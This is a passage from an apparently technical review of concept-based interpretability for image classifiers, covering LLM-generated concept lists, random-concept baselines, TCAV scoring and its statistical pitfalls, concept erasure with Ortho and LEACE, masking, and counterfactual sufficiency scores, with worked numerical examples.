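| too similar to a class name (above 0.85) | "a car", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
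| too similar to another concept (above 0.9) | "the ocean", which duplicates "the sea" | 154 |
| scarcely present in the training images, according to CLIP | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| poorly reproduced by the bottleneck layer (below 0.45) | "a bed", "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

The filters make explanations easier to read. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters hardly affected accuracy, which was 86.56 percent without filters and 86.26 percent with all of them.

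The filters also add preconceptions. Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of the cut-offs by trial and error to get the most useful and explainable models, so the procedure favours lists whose explanations look sensible. The fourth filter, which depends on CLIP, removed "legs" from the concept list for a dataset full of horses, deer, cats and dogs. CLIP responds weakly to the dataset's low-resolution images, and a concept it fails to recognise disappears from the list even if the network uses it.

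The method takes little computing time. Building a whole model took from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor, and the largest list had about 4,500 concepts. The method also works with unusual class names. With concepts from ConceptNet, a database of relations between common words, the bird classifier's accuracy was 2.19 percent because ConceptNet had no information about names such as "Groove billed Ani". With GPT-3's list, accuracy was 74.31 percent.

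But the result depends partly on chance. When the researchers generated the ImageNet list again, accuracy barely changed (71.89 percent, compared with an average of 71.95 before), while the explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts with different weights. Someone who saw only one explanation would not know that another run would have produced a different one.

Researchers still use this recipe. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retains the limit of 30 characters and the removal of near-duplicates. Across five separately generated lists for CIFAR-100, filtering reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest X-rays that have no concept labels. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images labels which ones are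 present. Oikarinen and colleagues were cautious about medicine, expecting ordinary CLIP to do poorly on specialised images. They recommended methods that use expert labels where these exist, and thought that automatic lists might work best in collaboration with an expert.

Gong and colleagues criticise such lists because language models often name properties that an image can't show, such as the taste of a food or the behaviour of a bird. The models also write the lists without reference to the training images or the network, which may be unable to represent some of the concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that these lists contain spurious and hallucinated associations. In its comparison across four networks, general-purpose lists gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than lists written by a language model. This would favour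 general-purpose lists if accuracy were a good measure of a list's quality.

### Random words can be as accurate as meaningful ones

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that classification accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of long concept lists. They had GPT-3 name visual attributes that distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB, scored each image on these attributes with CLIP, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. They then replaced the attributes with random combinations of one to five English words. With 512 concepts, the classifier was as accurate with random words as with the attributes. Its accuracy with random words changed little at 256 concepts but dropped sharply at 64.

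Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random words when the list was long but better when it was short. The researchers suggest that the directions of random words are nearly perpendicular, so each score adds new information about the image. Phrases about coloured wings point in similar directions, so their scores largely repeat one another. With a short list, their relevance to birds matters more.

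The two-number example from the first section shows how meaningless concepts can preserve information. There, a face with activations (3, 1) scored 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4 for "gray hair". Suppose a list contains two nonsense concepts with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The face scores s₁ = 4 on the first and s₂ = 2 on the second. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half the difference is 1, so the scores contain both original activations. A linear classifier can therefore calculate the gray-hair score as

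0.5·s₁ + 1.5·s₂ − 1 = 4

whatever names the two concepts have. The same works for any number of activations, provided there are as many independent concepts as activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer may be enough, because the activations of real networks tend to vary in far fewer ways than their length suggests. On CIFAR-100, lists from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT models did only marginally better than random directions in equal number.

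Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached more than 85 percent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random letter strings as concepts, and again using terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. They attributed this to designs in which one linear layer computes the concepts and another computes the classes. Two such layers are equivalent to a single linear layer applied directly to the activations, so the concepts are redundant.

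Their remedy is to add a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concepts. With this step, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5 percent to about 60 percent, on a task where guessing gives 1 percent. The change makes accuracy more informative, but a model can still do fairly well with a meaningless list.

Accuracy is also more informative when an explanation is limited to a few concepts. SpLiCE typically gives each image between 5 and 20, and under that limit its caption words did much better at classification than 15,000 random directions. Yan and colleagues searched GPT-3's attributes for a short list that would separate CUB's bird species. With 32 attributes they reached 60.27 percent, compared with 40.58 percent for 32 drawn at random from the same pool. Searching a pool written for ImageNet's classes instead gave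 60.41 percent. ImageNet includes birds, but the result still suggests that a search guided by accuracy doesn't need a list written for the task.

With 32 of the CUB bird dataset's own attributes, also scored by CLIP, accuracy was only 28.69 percent. But this does not show whether people or language models write better lists, because Yan and colleagues chose GPT-3's attributes for how well they separated the species, and CUB's by how confident the human annotators had been.

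Researchers can at least test a list against nonsense, as *Concept Flow Models* (2026) does with random phrases. Tapli and colleagues also propose a score that researchers can calculate before any training. An image-and-text model rates every concept for an image, and the 100 highest ratings are converted into shares that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares, which is 0 if one concept has the entire share and 4.61 if all 100 are equal. For the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 with GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 with Roman law concepts and 4.57 with random strings. On the bird photographs, CUB's human-made attributes scored 4.31, not far below the 4.49 for Roman law. Researchers can use the score to detect a list unrelated to the images, but not to learn which concepts the network being explained uses, because the calculation doesn't involve that network.

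### The bias towards expected concepts

A list can contain only relevant concepts and still omit the one that matters. Asking a language model for the most important features of a class tends to produce the features a well-informed person would name, which conflicts with Bjøru and colleagues' rule against choosing concepts by expectation. For the hand of a young child, a language model would probably describe the bones and not a hospital tag. Oikarinen and colleagues' question about things commonly seen around an object is more likely to reveal a shortcut, but only if the shortcut is common in the world rather than peculiar to the dataset.

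Some newer work asks language models directly for suspicious concepts. *SpurLens* (2025) has GPT-4 propose misleading cues for each kind of object, and warns that relying on one language model may bias the proposals. As a check, it repeats the request for 94 classes with two other language models, which propose very similar cues. This agreement suggests that the list depends little on the choice of model, but the list may still be incomplete, because language models trained on similar text may miss the same cues.

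*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences that language models do not mention when they explain their answers. It gives a language model examples of the task and asks which concepts might sway a malicious or biased person, including ones that a dishonest person would use without admitting it. Unlike the label-free prompts, this prompt includes examples, so the proposals are tied to the actual data. They still reflect human prejudice, so they may miss accidental patterns in the training data that a network relies on but no person would use.

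*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead tests the list of expected concepts against the network. Users write down valid and spurious concepts, compare them with those the network's components appear to encode, and add unexpected ones to the list. This revealed that one classifier associated the class "ox" with palm trees. When the researchers ran the classifier on images containing the spurious features, combining several in one image raised its score for "ox" further.

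## Scoring a concept by the network's sensitivity to its direction

Any long list of candidates contains concepts that don't affect the network's output, so a researcher needs an importance score to find the ones that do. The first widely used score was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which tests how the output responds to movement along a concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define some of the concepts.

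### How TCAV works

The procedure starts with the linear probe described earlier, fitted to separate the activations h(x) of the concept's examples from those of random images. The probe's weights form the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the concept direction v.

The researcher then picks a class k, such as "old", and a set of inputs that belong to it. Let g_k be the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class k, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For an input x, the gradient ∇g_k(h(x)) lists how fast that score would rise with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by v gives the directional derivative, or sensitivity:

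S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the inputs for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every input towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost every input away from it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has two activations, that the direction for "gray hair" is v = (0.8, −0.6), and that five photographs of old people have these gradients for the class "old":

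| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.06 | no |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

Sensitivity differs from activation strength, since S(x) can be large for a photograph without any gray hair. It also differs from Bjøru and colleagues' sufficiency score, although they class both as concept attributions. The sufficiency score is the probability that changing the concept would switch the prediction, whereas TCAV measures only the effect of the first tiny step in the concept's direction.

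### The significance test

A linear classifier produces a direction from any two sets of images, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a slightly different test. They fit 30 directions for the concept and compare their scores with those of directions that separate one set of random images from another. A concept passes if the two average scores differ significantly (p < 0.01). This test doesn't assume that meaningless directions score exactly 0.5 on average, although they usually come close.

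Both tests are better suited to checking one concept than to screening a long list. If a researcher tests 1,000 concepts that the network ignores, about ten will pass at p < 0.01 by chance. Kim and colleagues correct their threshold for only two hypotheses, so a long list needs a stronger correction.

A concept can be statistically significant without being important, even after correction. For example, if the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also redraws only the random images, not the concept examples. If every example of "gray hair" shows a man, all 500 directions will partly represent "man", and their consistent scores will easily pass the test.

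### Signs without sizes

TCAV counts a sensitivity of 0.01 and one of 2.2 equally. If the sensitivity to glasses were 0.01 for all five photographs in the example, glasses would score 1.0 and gray hair 0.6, even though the average sensitivity to gray hair is about 50 times as large. Kim and colleagues point out that a researcher could use a measure that accounts for size.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Suppose a new random sample moves the gray-hair direction from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.6, −0.8). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the sensitivity of the second photograph falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and the score drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The concept now appears to count against "old", although the average sensitivity is still positive, at 0.28.

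More data often does not solve this problem. In most experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, which covered images, tables and text, additional random examples made the direction more stable but not the TCAV score. They attribute this mainly to inputs whose true sensitivity is close to zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate will be positive about half the time, however precise it becomes. They warn that a practitioner could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

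When only linear steps follow a layer, the gradient at that layer is the same for every input. A direction's sensitivities then all have the same sign, so its score is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out for this reason.

### Concepts that share a direction

To study correlated concepts, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images of four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. They trained networks on three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The directions for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in each successive version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two directions for the same concept.

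This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangle", which is defined without reference to colour. For the network trained on the first version, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. For the network trained on the second, red did too. The researchers consider it unlikely that this network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This is good evidence that the network didn't need red, but red could still have raised the class score a little without causing any errors.

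They recommend computing the cosine similarities between the directions of related concepts and comparing them with what one would expect. Opposites, for example, should not be the most similar pair. This check can also reveal unexpected meanings. In Elements, where each object has only one colour, the direction for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not blue" and "not green".

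A direction can encode a concept's position in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues fitted separate directions for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand direction had a high score, while the right-hand direction's score often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. This helps a researcher test whether a network treats the two sides differently, but it is misleading if the examples of a concept happen to show it in one place. In a convolutional network, which keeps a grid of activations for the positions in an image, a researcher can check for this by plotting the size of the direction's weights at each position.

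### Layers and negative examples

A concept also has a different direction in each layer, and its scores in different layers can conflict. In one network trained on Elements, the shape "cross" appeared to favour a class in one layer and count against it in the next, although probes recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy in both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at regular intervals along the first direction, which real networks are unlikely to do.

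They measured the disagreement with a consistency score. If p is the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above that of random directions, the consistency score is

|2(p − 0.5)|

It is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. If six of eight layers are on one side, it is 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Evenly split (score of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
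| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

On average, more than nine in ten layers agree. But someone who tests a single layer cannot know whether a concept is one of the exceptions, so the researchers recommend testing several.

The choice of negative examples caused the most trouble in a medical case. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted directions for dermatologists' criteria, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as negatives, the probes were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but opposite concepts often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for "regular vascular structures" was similar only to the one for "irregular vascular structures". The researchers suspected that this was because the two concepts shared negatives,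 and concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores.

Yet many of the scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect. The probe's accuracy on new images therefore needs to be checked even when a score is plausible and statistically significant. In their other experiments, Nicolson and colleagues focused mainly on directions whose probes were at least 90 percent accurate.

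The choice of negatives can also make the score more specific. Kim and colleagues fit what they call relative directions, using images of dots and mesh as the negatives for stripes. The score then measures sensitivity to stripes as opposed to those two textures. This helps to separate similar concepts, but it makes each concept's score depend on which others are on the list.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

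Several fixes replace the linear classifier because its weights, though good for telling two groups apart, may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (first posted in 2022, presented at a conference in 2025) attributes this to distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept that help the classifier separate the groups.

Suppose that gray hair raises the first of two activations by 1, and that bright lighting raises both equally. A classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). If photos with and without gray hair are equally bright on average, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0), which is what gray hair actually changes. If a network's score for "old" depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of (0,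 −1), the classifier's direction gives a sensitivity of 1 before scaling, while the difference in averages correctly gives 0. But if the gray-haired people were photographed in brighter light, the difference in averages would include the lighting too, because this method removes distractors but not concepts correlated with gray hair.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) also uses averages, mainly to save time. It subtracts the average activations of all the examples, concept and random together, from the average for the concept's examples. This gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the random ones. Across the networks tested, this was on average 46.4 times as fast as fitting a classifier. For ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, one direction took 1.1 seconds instead of 50.5. At those speeds, fitting 500 directions for each of 1,000 candidates in one layer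 would take about six days instead of about ten months.

The directions were also more stable. When the researchers redrew the random images for ViT-B/16, directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.408 for the classifier's. Probe accuracy was about the same, at 82 and 81 percent. When they repeated one of the original TCAV experiments, dots and stripes were more important than zigzags for recognising ladybirds under both methods. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the stripes are blades of grass.

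The other line of repair changes how the score counts sensitivities. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each yes/no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of S(x) across random samples and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Under their assumptions, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 0.69 and one of −0.1 as 0.31, instead of 1 and 0. For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance of the vote falls from 1/4 to 1/12. It stays there however many examples the researcher adds, because τ shrinks along with the estimate.

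The two groups give conflicting advice about how to use a fixed number of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them into several modest runs and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using them all to fit one direction, because a flatter version of their formula then gives the same score on average as the split runs, with about a third less variance. Splitting the images is better for the original yes/no count, while fitting one direction is better for anyone willing to replace that count.

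### Which faults matter for ranking

A researcher who only wants to shorten a list of concepts needs the right order, not exact scores, and random variation does limited harm to the order. Schnoor and colleagues compared scores for ten bird attributes in the CUB photographs and found that smoothing the votes left the rankings almost unchanged. But they had chosen attributes with plenty of examples, whereas a long list also contains rare ones.

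Rare concepts are at a disadvantage because noise pulls scores towards 0.5. In the researchers' model, the expected vote for an input is Φ(√n · μ/σ), where n is the number of examples used to estimate each direction, μ is the true sensitivity and σ is the noise from a single example. If μ/σ is 0.1, the expected vote is 0.69 with 25 examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. A concept could therefore rise far up the ranking just because someone collected more images of it. Using the same number of examples for every candidate removes this advantage.

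Because the score ignores the size of the sensitivities, it is less reliable for ranking concepts than for testing one. Several candidates can tie at 1.0, and weak but consistent influences can outrank strong ones that affect only some inputs. Sorting by the raw score would also put concepts that count strongly against a class at the bottom, so it is better to sort by distance from 0.5. That still misses a concept that raises the class output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half. Averaging the absolute sensitivities would detect such a concept, although noise can inflate the average.

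Shared directions and badly chosen negatives are the most serious faults, because they shift the score in the same way in every run. Schnoor and colleagues fitted directions for the bird attributes both by pooling all the photographs and by comparing birds only within each species. The resulting scores could differ considerably, and smoothing does not remove such differences. When a researcher first narrows the list, however, wrongly dropping a concept is worse than wrongly keeping one. If "red" stays on the list because its direction resembles that of "triangle", a later test that changes only the colour can eliminate it, but a concept dropped because the researcher tested the wrong layer will not be tested again. This is a reason to keep any candidate that scores far from 0.5 in at least one layer where its probe is accurate.

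## Scoring a concept by removing or changing it

TCAV measures how the output would respond to a tiny step along a concept's direction. A more direct test is to remove the concept, or switch it from absent to present, and measure how much the output changes. Some researchers erase the concept from the activations halfway through the network. Others cover the part of the image that shows it, or generate a new image in which the concept has changed. These tests can rank concepts very differently from TCAV.

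### Erasing a concept from the activations

An erasure procedure replaces the activations z = h(x) with a vector r that no longer contains the concept. The rest of the network then computes g(r), and the drop from g(z) to g(r) can serve as the concept's importance score. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses a yes/no version, in which a concept is necessary for a prediction if erasing it changes the predicted class.

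The simplest procedure removes the part of z that lies along the concept direction c, which has length 1:

r = z − (z · c)c

Removing a concept with direction c leaves activations that are perpendicular to c. Other concepts' directions are rarely perpendicular to c, so their scores change too. Suppose "gray hair" has the direction (1, 0), "old" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a face has activations (2, 1). The face scores 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2 for "old". Removing gray hair leaves (0, 1), which scores only 0.8 for "old". If the network then stops predicting "old", the cause may be the lost information about age rather than the lost hair colour.

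The same study proposes a procedure called Ortho to prevent this. It sets the erased concept's score to zero, keeps the scores of all the other concepts in the vocabulary, and otherwise changes z as little as possible:

r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept directions, and G = CᵀC contains their dot products with one another. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. The vector t lists the desired scores, which are 0 for an erased concept and the original score for any other. In the example, the desired scores are 0 for gray hair and 2 for "old", so the new activations are (0, 2.5).

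Preserving the other concepts can require a large change to the activations when two directions are similar. If the direction for "old" were (0.95, 0.31), the same face would need activations of about (0, 7.1) to keep its score for "old". A network may never produce such activations for a real photograph, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Near-synonyms in a vocabulary therefore make this kind of erasure less trustworthy. The score also depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary, because adding one similar to "gray hair" changes what Ortho has to preserve when it erases gray hair.

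Both procedures rely on the concept direction being right. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, works from labelled examples instead. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the concept's label. After this change, no linear classifier can predict the label with a lower average error than a classifier that gives every input the same answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the formula as

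r = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (z − μ)

where μ is the average of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(+1/2) rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the part that is correlated with the label, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, this removes at most one direction from the rescaled activations, and the formula simplifies to

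r = z − s(z)·δ, with s(z) = δᵀΣ⁺(z − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ)

where δ is the average of the activations with the concept minus the average without it.

The lighting example from the previous section shows why LEACE can work better than deleting a probe's direction. In that example, gray hair raises the first of two activations by 1, and bright lighting raises both equally. Suppose half the photographs show gray hair and both groups have an average brightness of 0. Then δ = (1, 0), and s(z) is the first activation minus the second minus 0.5. At brightness 2, a photograph of a gray-haired person has activations (3, 2), and one of someone without gray hair has (2, 2). LEACE turns both into (2.5, 2), which removes the hair colour and keeps the lighting. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1), would give (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 2), so another classifier could still tell them apart. According to *MidSteer* (2026),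 deleting a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE that applies when the activations are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

In this example, LEACE moves both people to the same point, halfway between having gray hair and not having it, rather than giving the gray-haired person hair of another colour. The resulting score therefore measures how much the network uses information about hair colour, not what it would predict if the hair were brown.

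LEACE also removes whatever tends to accompany the concept. In the CelebA causal model, men with gray hair are much more likely to be old than men without it. If age and gray hair each add a fixed amount to the activations, δ contains the effect of gray hair plus part of the effect of age. Erasing "gray hair" would then also remove some information about age, and the score for gray hair would include the effect of both removals.

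Some information about the concept can also remain. The layers after the cut are usually non-linear and may detect patterns that a linear classifier misses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can rank examples by the concept when examples with and without it have the same average score. Suppose every gray-haired face scores 0, while two-thirds of the other faces score −1 and one-third score 2. Both groups average 0, but a gray-haired face scores higher than two-thirds of the others.

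According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), another erasure method, RLACE, trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training a restricted transformation of the activations to prevent that recovery. SPLINCE imposes the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task. This helps someone who wants to remove gender from a model without making it less accurate. SPLINCE is less suitable for measuring a concept's importance, because preserving the evidence for the label "old" may also preserve part of the evidence that gray hair provides.

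*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* compared three methods of erasing a concept (Ortho, LEACE and a procedure based on SpLiCE), and none was consistently best. LEACE was slow because it needed a new matrix calculation for every combination of concepts, and in several cases it reached the ten-hour limit without finding any set of concepts sufficient for a prediction. The SpLiCE procedure describes the activations as a weighted sum of a few concepts, sets the erased concept's weight to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. Rebuilding changes the activations even when nothing is erased. For the two VGG19 networks, it changed the predictions so often that the researchers dropped the procedure. Users of erasure can check for this problem by running the procedure with no concept selected and counting how many predictions change.

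### When different removal rules agree

Some methods first describe an input by a list of concept values, v₁ to v_k, and then compute the output from those values with a function γ. A researcher can score a concept in such a model in several ways:

- Insertion starts with all values at zero, restores only vᵢ and records the change in the output.
- Occlusion starts with the full list, sets only vᵢ to zero and records how far the output falls.
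- Gradient-times-input multiplies vᵢ by the rate at which the output rises with it.

Kůr and colleagues prove that all three give the same score when γ is affine, meaning that the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values:

γ(v) = b + a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k

If γ is linear and aᵢ is the coefficient of vᵢ, every rule gives concept i the score aᵢvᵢ. For example, if γ(v) = 1 + 2v₁ + 3v₂, with v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 1, the first concept scores 1 under every rule. Inserting it alone raises the output from 1 to 2, removing it when both concepts are present lowers the output from 5 to 4, and multiplying its value by its rate gives 0.5·2 = 1.

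The rules can disagree when concepts interact. The next table gives the scores of two concepts when both are fully present and γ is not affine.

| How the output depends on the concepts | Insertion | Occlusion | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed: v₁v₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough: v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Insertion misses concepts that work only together, and occlusion misses concepts that can replace each other. Discarding every concept with an occlusion score of zero could therefore remove both concepts in an interchangeable pair.

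The affine case is common. Many methods that discover concepts automatically use an affine map from concept values back to the activations, and the last layer of most classifiers computes raw class scores with another. The equivalence usually fails once the network converts those scores into probabilities, or if the researcher splits the network at an earlier layer that is followed by non-linear steps.

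Kůr and colleagues measured the difference between the output of γ and the sum of the concept scores and the constant b on a 50-layer image classifier. With four methods that used affine maps, the typical error was below 0.00002 for all three rules. With a non-linear map and 50 concepts taken from the last convolutional stage, it was 3.49 for insertion, 4.20 for occlusion and 0.06 for gradient-times-input. The gradient-times-input scores therefore added up almost correctly, but individual scores could still be wrong because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total.

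### Hiding the concept in the image

Unlike erasure, which requires access to the network's activations, masking needs only its outputs. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) score a concept by covering the part of an image that shows it and measuring how much the predicted probability falls.

Their method starts with a word, such as "smiling", and uses an image-and-text model called SigLIP to turn it into a direction. It corrects for the gap between image and text embeddings and adjusts all the concept directions together until they are perpendicular. Next, it searches a collection of photographs for the 50 that best match the direction. SigLIP divides each photograph into small square patches, and the method hides every patch whose similarity to the concept exceeds

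μ_c + 1.5σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the patches' similarities. This covers about 7 percent of the patches.

The method can fill the hidden area in seven ways, including black, white, blur, random noise and a change of hue. For each photograph, it picks the fill that changes SigLIP's embedding most nearly along the concept's direction. It then runs the network M on the original x and the masked version x̃:

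local score = M(x) − M(x̃)

global score = average of the local scores / their standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the rank of concepts whose scores vary widely between images. Such variation may mean that SigLIP doesn't capture the word's meaning or that the photographs don't show the concept. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.2 on average, the concept scores 2 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.5 when it is 0.4. But the division also penalises a concept that matters a lot in some images and little in others, as gray hair did for men and women in the age classifier.

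Masking needs only a network's outputs, so it also works with networks that produce something other than a class. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten models that write captions for photographs, and measured how hiding each of 79 objects changed the probabilities of words such as "he" and "she". Ties were among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words in nine of the models, and cakes were among the top 20 for female words in seven.

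Scoring the CelebA concepts for two tasks by masking took 349 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 406 for TCAV. Only about 11 of the 349 seconds depended on the network being explained, so scoring the same concepts for another network would take about 11 seconds more, whereas TCAV would require repeating the whole computation.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot mask concepts without a location, such as lighting. Concepts with a location are also hard to isolate, because a mask usually hides everything in the same place. Covering the mouth, for example, hides both a smile and lipstick. A big nose and a pointy nose occupy the same part of the face, so the method can distinguish them only by using different photographs. Even then, it compares a pointy nose with a covered nose, not with a nose of another shape. Masking also cannot measure the effect of adding a concept,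 because it only removes things.

### Redrawing the image

A generated image can show the same face with a different nose, or add a feature that was missing. Bjøru and colleagues use such images to calculate the sufficiency score. It comes from the philosophy and statistics of causation, where the probability of sufficiency of a cause V for an outcome W is

P(W would be 1 if V were set to 1 | V = 0 and W = 0)

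This is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where neither occurred. In their framework, V is a concept and W is the network's prediction. The same definition covers removing a concept if the values of V are reversed.

Changing one concept may change others, so the score for a single image x is a sum over the possible consequences:

score(x) = Σ_d p(d | x, concept changed) · I[f(α(z′, w)) is the new prediction]

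Here d is one possible set of values for the concepts that depend on the changed one, and z′ is the full list of concept values after the change. As before, α generates the image and w is everything the vocabulary doesn't describe. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For the woman whose age score was 0.121, the classifier kept the label "young" only if she aged without gray hair or glasses. The causal model gives that outcome a probability of 0.879, so her score is 1 − 0.879 = 0.121.

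A group's score is the average over its images, counting only those that have the original prediction and don't yet have the new concept value. If the concept doesn't influence any other listed concept, each image scores 0 or 1, so the group's score is the share of predictions that switch. In the attractiveness model, noses, eyebrows and smiles don't influence any other listed concept.

Counting switches makes the score easy to interpret, but it leaves out changes that don't cross the decision boundary. Raising the probability of "attractive" from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a switch, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.45 does not. A concept with a moderate effect on every image can therefore score zero if most images are far from the boundary.

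### TCAV and sufficiency on the same classifier

Bjøru and colleagues calculated both scores for their attractiveness classifier. The following results are for women the classifier rated unattractive. The TCAV score for removing a concept uses the reversed direction, −v.

| Change | TCAV score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.835 | 0.000 |
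| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.350 |
| Add a smile | 0.642 | 0.242 |
| Add a beard shadow | 0.256 | 0.139 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.182 | 0.177 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 |

A vocabulary made of the two highest-scoring concepts would contain arched and bushy eyebrows if scored by TCAV, but big and pointy noses if scored by sufficiency. Across all eleven changes that have both scores for women, including three not shown here, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.06.

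For men, both methods would select arched eyebrows, but for opposite reasons. Adding them has the highest TCAV score, 0.977. According to the sufficiency scores, adding them switches the rating to "attractive" only 0.3 percent of the time, while removing them does so 21.4 percent of the time. The methods again differ on the other concept, with TCAV selecting bushy eyebrows and sufficiency selecting a pointy nose.

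The researchers attribute the disagreement to correlated concepts. TCAV learns its direction from photographs of people with arched eyebrows, so the direction may also include other features those people share, whereas the generator is supposed to change only the eyebrows. Makeup is plausibly one of these features, because the researchers' causal model links it to arched eyebrows and changing makeup alone often switched the rating.

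Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect direction. TCAV ignores the size of a concept's effect on each prediction, so a concept with a weak but consistent effect can score near 1 while rarely changing a prediction. This could explain a TCAV score of 0.995 alongside a sufficiency score of 0.034. It does not explain why removing arched eyebrows made women more likely to be rated attractive than adding them did. A small part of the difference may arise because the sufficiency scores cover only young women, while the TCAV scores cover women of all ages.

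The image generator can also distort the sufficiency scores. It was trained on CelebA's yes/no labels, so it learned only a typical "young" face and a typical "old" one. When it changes the eyebrows of someone who is young but close to the boundary, it may also make the person look younger. If the rating then switches, the switch is counted as an effect of the eyebrows, even though the change in apparent age may have caused it. Bjøru and colleagues assume that this effect is negligible for the images they explain, but expect it to matter more generally.

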